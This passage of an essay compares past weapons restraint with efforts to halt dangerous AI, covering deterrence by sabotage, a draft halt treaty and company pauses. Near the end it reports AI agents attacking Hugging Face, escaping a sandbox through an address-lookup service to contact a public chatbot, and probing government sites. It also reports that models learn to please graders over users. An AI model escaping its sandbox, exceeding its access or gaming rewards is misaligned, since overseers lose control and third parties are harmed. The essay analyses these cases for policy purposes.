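President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". American trials in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over large areas, but the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that biological weapons were cheap, so developing them would mainly show poorer countries how to threaten the United States.

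In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union then enlarged its programme. In 1973 it began setting up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, but in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

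The Soviets ran the programme partly because they wrongly believed the Americans still had one. Ken Alibek, once second in command of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind only when he toured the former American sites in 1991 and found no weapons programme. The United States had been telling the truth for 22 years, but had given the Soviets no good way to check.

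Strauss's fear about the hydrogen bomb therefore came true for biological weapons, which one side gave up and the other kept. As far as anyone knows, the Soviets gained no military advantage from keeping them, because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the treaty did not remove the risk of an accident at a Soviet plant.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses almost only one of the two. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, and a few biologists hoped to eventually build a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should build one.

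The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, because immune defences often work by fitting the shape of a germ's molecules. Viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have the same trouble. If the mirror bacterium could find enough food, it might spread through the environment and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling new evidence showed it would be safe.

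One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up after studying the risks. Synthetic biologists like her knew how they might build one, but they needed immunologists and ecologists to tell them what it could do if it escaped. Her change of mind is unusual among these cases because it didn't follow a lost war or an accident.

Scientists discussed the problem at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Scientists still disagree about how far the research should go. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, would make these medicines easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

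### When fear of a rival was mistaken, and when restraint held

Builders often overestimated their rivals. The Americans raced a German project that had already stalled, and Soviet biologists tried to match an American programme that no longer existed. In the late 1950s, the United States hurried to close a "missile gap" although the Soviets had decided against a large build-up. Strauss was right that the Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb, but they were not ahead.

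Governments also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet atomic bomb shocked American officials in 1949, although York notes that most atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that it would take four or five years. Western governments also failed for a long time to notice how large Biopreparat was. We can't tell from famous cases how often such fears are wrong, because historians have more to write about when someone was badly mistaken.

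Work was hardest to stop once thousands of people were doing it. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany was no longer a threat, because the people who stayed had found new reasons to finish. Adamala and her colleagues warned against building mirror cells when the goal was still distant and no large organisation depended on it.

Countries held back most easily from weapons that offered them little. Kahn's doomsday machine could not be controlled, and the United States could use nuclear weapons instead of biological ones. The hydrogen bomb was also hard to use, and the United States already had a substitute for it, but Truman approved it because he feared the Soviets would have one. An argument that a weapon is useless works only if it convinces the person who decides, and Truman listened more to people who thought falling behind was the greater danger.

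### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Ord thinks the history of the atomic bomb can inform decisions about AI, but warns against treating it as an exact guide. The most obvious difference between AI and the earlier cases is its commercial value. The General Advisory Committee could say that the hydrogen bomb had no known use outside war, and Nixon gave up no sales when he renounced biological weapons. An AI company that stopped developing AI would give up most of its income. Mirror life is a better model, because scientists can pursue mirror-image medicines without making a mirror bacterium. AI companies could likewise sell systems that people can switch off and refuse to build any that people can't.

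A limit on AI would be harder to define. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, and a mirror cell either lives or doesn't. AI models become more capable gradually, and the same data centre can be used to train a medical model one month and a dangerous one the next. The dispute about mirror ribosomes shows that a useful intermediate step can blur even a fairly clear limit, and nearly every step in AI development is useful.

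The builders are also private companies. The Manhattan Project employed about one in every thousand Americans at its peak, but a president could have ended it because it belonged to the government. No single person can now stop every company that might build prepotent AI. But companies have less power than a wartime army to silence people who leave. Rotblat had to invent a reason for going home, whereas Jacob Coxon told the public why he left Anthropic.

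The risk of igniting the atmosphere is a closer parallel to prepotent AI than the arms races are. A country that came second in the race for the hydrogen bomb could still retaliate, and the winner could decide not to use the bomb. A burning atmosphere would have killed everyone, whoever lit it and whatever they intended. In 1942, however, a few physicists could calculate whether it would happen from known laws and allow for what they didn't know, but nobody can yet calculate whether a prepotent system would be aligned. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, more than 10%, is over 30,000 times the higher of the two limits attributed to Compton, although his figure is a forecast for the whole industry and not a limit that any company has set.

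Sceptics can also use the history of the bomb to argue against delay. *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. The post concludes that pauses in AI development are similarly unlikely to make a long-term difference. But if researchers used a pause to learn how to align AI, the eventual system could be much less dangerous, whereas a few more years would not have made an atomic explosion any less deadly.

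## What could stop a government from building it?

A government could build prepotent AI itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb, or back companies that are building it. What would stop it depends on why it wants to build it. The threat of sabotage may deter a government that expects to finish before anyone interferes. A government that expects its rival to build anyway needs an agreement it can verify, and one that fears ending up under someone else's system might settle for a share in a jointly built system.

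### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump said it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it has also told AI companies to report incidents and is working to a 120-day deadline.

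In September Trump's administration decided to call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, so the announcement about leading the world in super intelligence may only mean having the best AI industry. It shows that the government wants to stay ahead of China, but not that anyone in the government wants a system that people could not stop, or has thought about how to recognise one.

Trump's remarks about limits on AI changed over the autumn. Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Two days later he said the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). When he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he still warned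 that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day he said the two leaders had agreed to "some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026)).

Little is known about what those guardrails would be. In September the White House announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved. In the same interview he called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week the Commerce Department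 had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries.

The military agreement limits how governments use AI but not what they build. A government could comply with it and still develop a prepotent system, because a system that outperforms all human research and industry could become unstoppable without being authorized to launch missiles.

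Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Three days before the meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* had published a much stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

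The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders have never heard of the danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had already described Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay calls on governments to set safety red lines and leave industry room to experiment, but it doesn't call on Chinese companies to slow down.

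Most of the essay is about other things, such as poor countries' lack of computing power and the harm done by "certain countries" that restrict exports. It says every state may choose its own way of governing AI. Because trust between the great powers is low, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and working up to harder ones. That is a sensible way to build trust if there is plenty of time, but governments may not have enough if AI models are already beginning to escape human control, as Qing Yuan says.

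Chinese companies are also interested in recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the idea very plain. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to become as capable as people, but not far more capable. If so, some of these companies could build a prepotent system without believing one was possible.

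Neither government has said whether it will build prepotent AI. Xi's standard, that AI must always remain under human control, would rule it out if he meant it literally. But a government can hold that standard sincerely and still drop it when it thinks its rival is about to finish building prepotent AI. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observed that, before the September summit, each country saw the other as the problem.

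### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments already have a good reason not to try for dominance through AI, because their rivals would wreck the project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time, but left a few months later to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning goes like this:

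1. A country that builds superintelligence first will either control it or lose control of it. If it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
2. Its rivals lose in both cases, so they will not sit and wait for it to finish.
3. They have the means to stop it. Spies can find out how far the project has got, and insiders or hackers can spoil training runs. If that fails, a rival can attack power plants and data centres, with missiles if necessary.
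4. A government that expects all this will not make an obvious bid for dominance.

The three authors used the argument against a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for AI. They thought China would notice a huge government data centre in the desert and would resist permanent inferiority or extinction. They also wanted governments to keep chips away from terrorists and to make more of their own, so a war over Taiwan would not cut off their supply.

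To deter a builder, MAIM has to convince it that it can't finish. The builder doesn't have to care about extinction, trust its rival or doubt its own safety work. This is MAIM's greatest attraction, since a leader who thinks the extinction risk is a hoax can still understand that someone might bomb a data centre.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, when it can no longer save anyone, so the enemy may doubt that the country would go through with it. Sabotage comes before the disaster and might prevent it, so a country that fears being dominated or killed has a strong reason to carry out the threat. But a country that relies on sabotage can't wait until it has been attacked, as a country with missile submarines can. It has to act before its rival's system becomes prepotent, because by definition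 nobody can stop the system after that.

The threat also has to outweigh what the builder expects to gain from the project. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 0.7 and a successful attempt to build alone at 0.8, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. If sabotage returns everyone to where they were, the government loses nothing by trying and might as well try. If sabotage leaves it 0.1 worse off than restraint would have, it should hold back once the chance of sabotage is above 50%. If the loss is only 0.05, the chance has to be above 67%. Wasted money, a damaged power grid and the risk of war can all make failure worse for the builder, but the risk of war is also bad for the saboteur.

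Rivals can easily see a project's data centres, and Cottier and Bye estimated one site's capacity from satellite pictures alone. But the pictures don't show what the chips inside are doing, so rivals might not detect a project in time. A company could, for example, discover a much better training method and use it in a data centre that had looked the same for years. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage to fill this gap, which is plausible because AI companies have poor security. But the better the companies protect themselves against thieves and terrorists, as they should, the less their rivals will know. The paper proposes that governments agree to some transparency, including inspections by AI systems that could confirm whether a site was breaking the rules without revealing its other secrets. Governments that trusted each other enough for that would already be most of the way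 to an agreement.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. The paper describes AI that does AI research without people as the most destabilising step, since it could turn a small lead into a large one within months. That is a reasonable place for a red line, but companies approach it gradually. Amodei notes that recursive self-improvement ranges from using a model to filter data to letting it build its own successor. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and Zhipu has announced that it wants a model that trains itself. No government has said that either company has crossed the line, and nobody has explained how much further they could go before they did. A vague line can deter a cautious government, which will stay well back from it, but a government that thinks it is being careful may also cross it without knowing.

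Sabotage could also start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that governments have milder options than missiles, and should tell each other in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would help, but a leader whose data centre has just been blown up may not be reassured that the attacker had announced its policy in advance.

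Past cases suggest that sabotage delays a determined government but does not stop it. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to make material for a bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war, but Iran went on to install many more. The obvious response to MAIM would also be to disperse and hide the project, which would make it harder to sabotage again or inspect.

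Secretly sabotaging AI training also carries a danger that sabotaging centrifuges did not, because a ruined centrifuge enriches no uranium but a spoiled training run still produces a model. If the model is useless, its developers will notice and start again. If the sabotage damages the model's behaviour in ways they don't notice, they may deploy a system that is as capable as they intended but less well aligned. To avoid that danger, a saboteur would have to break the project openly, which is the kind of attack most likely to provoke retaliation.

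The United States also has far more computing power than China, spread over many sites and several companies, so China would have much more to sabotage. The country that is behind has the stronger reason to attack but may lack the means, and the country that is ahead may conclude that it can absorb the damage. Trump's confidence that America is far ahead suggests that the threat has not deterred him. Sabotage is probably most effective at deterring a single large, visible project that would take years to finish, and least effective against a short final sprint by several companies at once.

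### A treaty that halts the work

Researchers at MIRI have drafted an agreement that governments could sign instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could keep making specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

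The agreement has to change the belief that somebody will build prepotent AI anyway. In a trust dilemma, each country would hold back if it expected the other to, so only this belief makes racing sensible. Each government therefore needs to verify for itself that the other has stopped. The draft agreement limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and limits chips by how they compare with Nvidia's H100.

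| Activity | Rule | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden | Inspectors at data centres, later also devices built into chips |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval | The same, plus checks that developers use only approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free | None |
| Keeping more computing power than 16 H100s in one place | Only in monitored facilities | Sales records, power use, intelligence, surprise inspections |
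| Research towards superintelligence, or that would defeat the checks | Forbidden | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence |

The draft sets a low limit on training. Two open models from 2025 exceeded it: DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow, and gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

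A group with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could not do much harm at this limit. Running them at half the top speed of their fastest common setting, it would need about a week for 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴. Inspectors can ignore such groups for now. But each year, better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third of what it was. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do what takes nearly 3,900 today, and inspectors would have to look for dangerous projects in ordinary offices.

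That is why the draft also restricts research, which it describes as normally a bad idea. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power developers needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery like that might come without warning. According to the draft, only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough for governments to know who they are. That may be true of people, but inspectors can't interview every copy of the AI models that now do a growing share of the research.

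### Would the checks work?

Chips are easier to monitor than ideas because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments can therefore record new chips as they leave the factory. Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling suggests that the United States cannot locate all the chips it has exported. The draft treaty would have every member's police and intelligence agencies search for existing chips. Scher and colleagues reject a scheme in which owners come forward voluntarily, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

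Each country would also gather its own evidence rather than rely entirely on a common inspectorate. This is an advantage over the Baruch Plan, which failed partly because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Here both sides would stop training at the same time and start gathering evidence immediately.

Even imperfect inspections can help, both by making cheating less likely and by reducing the loss to a country whose rival cheats. In the two-country example, a country that values mutual restraint a little more than building alone needs to be 72% sure that its rival will hold back, because it loses 0.26 if the rival cheats. If inspectors catch the cheating early enough for the country to resume work and halve that loss, it needs to be only 57% sure. If they catch it early enough to cut the loss to 0.05, 33% is enough.

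How early other members must catch a violation depends on how fast a country could break out of the agreement. The draft treaty leaves existing chips in place, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run almost immediately. If members had dismantled their chips and chip factories, a government that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues considered this option but thought the treaty would be easier to accept if members kept their chips, so they rely on other members to react quickly.

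If export controls and sanctions failed to stop a country, treaty members could use any other means they had to disrupt its project. This last resort resembles MAIM, except that the members would have written down the red line and inspected the sites, and most of the world would be on the same side. Sabotage is much less likely to lead to a wider war when the target has broken a rule it agreed to, or when every major power has warned it.

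The draft aims to stop development before anyone trains a model that can largely automate AI research, but the leading models have come much closer to that point in the year since MIRI published it. The draft aims to stop this early because governments would later have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. Copies of such a model could keep improving algorithms on chips that inspectors believe are answering customers' questions.

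Another objection is that the treaty would hand governments the tools of a police state, including inspectors in every data centre and lists of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and somebody could control it. If it is far away, the surveillance would start now for a benefit that might never come.

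### Who might refuse?

The United States would give up the most, as is stated openly in the draft, because a common limit on training would erase its lead. A government that sees leadership as the purpose of its AI policy will find this objection decisive, unless it comes to believe that it would lose its lead anyway or that winning the race would be disastrous. China would lose less, but it would have to let foreigners into its data centres. *Qiushi* insists that each state may choose its own form of regulation, which does not suggest that they would be welcome.

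Smaller countries matter because a halt by the United States and China alone would only gain time. According to the draft, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped, and the next country might need a couple of years if both did. The authors expect most governments to join once the two superpowers press them to, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, and they propose sanctions against the rest. Few countries could resist both superpowers for long. A country that signs and then cheats in secret is a harder problem. The authors admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of tearing up the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

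They also admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. Inspections can show a government that its rival has stopped, but they cannot make that government want to stop. In the variant of the two-country example where each prefers to build alone even if the other holds back, honest inspectors would only confirm to each side that it could build alone. The treaty would then need its sanctions from the first day, and it could work mainly by trust only after leaders changed their minds about the danger.

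### Pause first and negotiate, or slow down alone?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group has its own design for such a deal, called Plan A, and mentions MIRI's draft, which it calls Plan S, as another possibility. The United States should resume development only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. Under this Plan B, it would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

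In the essay Lifland was answering, Dario Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He prefers rules within the United States, including a 60- to 90-day wait before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one.

The AI Futures Project and Amodei disagree mostly about how much time is needed. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that, so China has to be part of the plan. In its forecasting model, the waiting period would delay fully automated AI research by about two months if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. The estimate is very uncertain, but a delay of that size is much shorter than a lead of six to nine months.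 Amodei hopes a year or two of extra research would be enough, and the United States might manage most of that alone by also keeping its advantage in chips, but no domestic rule could provide ten years if that much time is needed.

Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a good argument against stopping alone for long, but a weak one against a halt that also binds China. The benefits of AI are not a decisive argument against a halt either, because MIRI's draft would leave existing and specialised AI available. The main disagreement is over whether companies can build the technology safely, as Amodei believes. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

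The heads of the leading AI companies have some influence over whether a pause is feasible. A president who wanted a pause could announce it much more easily if they had asked for one. When they say instead that a pause can't happen, they give both governments a reason not to try.

However, an American pause might not persuade China of anything. Soviet biologists dismissed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as a trick. A pause would be a stronger signal if Chinese experts could see the idle training clusters, or if the Americans announced beforehand how long it would last and what China had to do to extend it. Otherwise, China might assume that the work had moved somewhere secret, or use the six months to advance its own AI work.

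Plan B could also make China less willing to join a slowdown. Its strategies for holding China back could include tighter controls on chips, and *Qiushi* already blames export controls for destroying the trust that cooperation requires. But the controls also keep the American lead large enough to allow a slowdown. The United States could solve part of this problem by offering to relax them in exchange for inspections. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the chips it was still allowed to buy, so the offer may be worth less each year.

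### Sharing one system

A country may race to build a powerful AI system because it is unwilling to live under someone else's. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger argue that a share in one such system would give the country less reason to build another. Sharing control is therefore a safety measure as well as a matter of fairness. They add that each party is prone to its own kinds of risk-taking, which a second party with a say in decisions can restrain.

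A government in a race has to stop believing that coming second means losing everything. In the two-country example, a race was worth 0.42 to each country. Suppose the two countries instead run one project together, with the 20% risk of catastrophe that a single builder faces, and each values a safe result at 0.95. The joint project is then worth 0.76 to each, which is far more than the race but less than the 0.9 each would get if nobody built the system. It would be better than building nothing only if the risk were below about 5%. A joint project can remove the fear of a rival, but it doesn't make the system any more worth building, and politicians who have just signed a historic partnership may find that hard to see.

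A second party's veto is valuable if that party makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each partner has a 5% chance of judging a deadly system safe, and both must approve the system before they deploy it. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. If half of the variation in their errors comes from a common source, the figure is about 1.2%, and if they rely entirely on the same tests, it is 5%, the same as for one partner alone. Engineers who share an office and a deadline will tend to drift towards the last case through groupthink. The best protection is for each country to keep a separate team of evaluators who did not help to build the system and do not report to anyone who did.

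Partners also have to agree on what the system should do, and they may disagree about facts as well as values. Critch's *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that when two parties with different beliefs share a system, giving each a fixed share of influence usually leaves both worse off, in their own judgment, than they could be. An efficient system gives more weight over time to whichever party better predicted what it observes.

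Suppose two countries start with equal influence, and one thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening while the other thinks it has a 40% chance. If it happens, the first country's share of influence rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If it doesn't, that share falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. By its own estimate, each country expects to end up with 58% of the influence, so both will gladly sign, even though one of them will get less than it expected.

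A disappointed partner could pull out of a project to build ordinary software, but nobody can stop a prepotent system once it is deployed. A country whose influence had shrunk would have to live with the result permanently. Its veto would protect it only until deployment, after which its share would depend on the system staying aligned.

### Proposals for joint projects

The most ambitious proposals would let one international body build advanced AI and forbid everyone else to. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes such a body and a moratorium on development outside it. The moratorium is essential because countries that could join the project and still run their own would use what they learned from the other members to get ahead.

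Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a more modest model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was a consortium that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Votes depended on investment, and the American share was at first about 61%. The leading country therefore gave up very little, which makes a similar AI project easier for the United States to accept. But the Soviet Union stayed out and helped set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks was harmless, but an AI consortium that China refused to join would leave the most important reason to race in place and might strengthen it by uniting China's competitors.

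Scher and colleagues reject joint development as an alternative to their treaty for now, because the people running an international project would understand alignment no better than companies do. They allow for a globally monitored project later, as one of the conditions for lifting the ban. Waiting seems right, because a joint project that starts before anyone can align a prepotent system would remove the pressure of competition but still aim to build one. It would also be very hard to cancel once two superpowers had paid for it.

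Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears close to this kind of cooperation. When reporters asked about cooperation with China in September, Trump said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." Xinhua reported that he called for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy at the Shenzhen meeting, but nothing suggests that he meant a shared frontier model. In 2026, China helped found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Qing Yuan presents as a response to poorer countries' demands for a voice. The organization is a forum for AI development and governance and has no AI system to share.

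A country with a nine-month lead is understandably reluctant to share control. It would be paying for half of a system it thinks it could soon own outright, and its partner's engineers would learn how to build it. If the partnership then collapsed, the race would resume with a smaller gap between the two sides and both better informed. Katzke and Futerman's argument is the best answer to this, since a leader that expects its rival to steal its results or attack its data centres can't count on having the system to itself. MAIM might therefore make shared control more attractive, because the leader would expect to end up with no system if it refused to share.

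### What the partners could do to everyone else

Two governments that controlled the only prepotent system would have little reason to consider other countries' interests. Most of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and China, so a pact between them would face hardly any competition. They could use the system to divide markets, protect each other's leaders from opposition or settle border disputes in each other's favour. MIRI's treaty has a milder form of this problem. Its executive council would begin with the same two members, but they would be enforcing a halt and would not have a superintelligence.

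Adding members to a joint project would make collusion harder and decisions slower. It could also give a vote to people who will never be able to build prepotent AI but will have to live with it. A vote would give a country something to lose if the project failed, and without one it might reasonably decide to sabotage the project. Members would have to vote on the system's purpose as well as how the profits are divided, because a share of the profits wouldn't protect a country from being governed by someone else's system.

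A joint project would also put everything worth seizing in one place, which Davidson and his co-authors advise against in their work on preventing coups. Partners who watch each other could make a coup harder, because a general or an engineer would have to deceive two governments. But if the plotters succeeded, their opponents would have no second system to use. Competing projects offer some protection against a tyrant but make the race more dangerous, which is a good reason to doubt that either arrangement is acceptable for a system that nobody can switch off.

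## What could stop a company from building it?

A company is easier to stop than a government. Regulators can order it to withdraw a product, courts can award damages against it, and it needs researchers, chips and outside funding. But a company that sincerely believes it is the safest builder can respond to all this pressure by arguing that a less careful company will take its place if it gives way. A deterrent that works only on cynical companies would fail in the central case of deliberate development, in which well-meaning developers overrate their own system.

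### Slowing down voluntarily

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two ways Anthropic was slowing itself down. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

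Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their forecasting model to estimate how much time these steps would gain. They did the same for the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
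| 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | – |

The six-week delay achieves little because Anthropic's other research continues, and the January training run can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The 14-day wait does more, but only if Anthropic keeps it up while AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. Amodei has so far called the wait an experiment.

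Häggström's simpler calculation assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. He assumed no progress during the waits, but Anthropic can keep using its older models, which is probably why Lifland's figure is smaller. Häggström would normally be grateful for three more months of life, but he points out that Amodei could also abandon the project.

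By either estimate, the gain is much smaller than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Even the legal waiting period would provide only two months. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise the technique before it needs a longer wait.

OpenAI's pauses were more drastic. It stopped training for two weeks in late July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI promised more secure test environments, closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning and more alignment research.

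About a month later, another agent escaped. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent was working on a search task without internet access. It found that it could still reach a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training again and said it would also stop running its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems.

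OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It also expected to pause again. By November it was launching new versions of Astra. The two pauses changed how OpenAI tests its models, but the company decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and it never suggested that it might need to stop building them.

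### What should a limit measure?

A company that promises to limit its models' capability needs a way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and the number falls as its predictions improve. Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

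Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own results and called the measure an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it would work badly as a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could easily game it. He thinks it would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants.

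The last objection concerns safety as well as speed. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, has studied OpenAI's models during reinforcement learning. It found that as training progresses, models can become more likely to do what the grader rewards rather than what users ask for. A limit on perplexity might therefore encourage training that makes models harder to align.

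In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much such a limit would slow progress. He compared models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true at the frontier, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, a much longer delay than any of the waiting periods would cause. However, Ivanov considers this the most a limit could achieve and doubts that the result would transfer to the frontier, particularly once companies put all their effort into methods the limit doesn't restrict.

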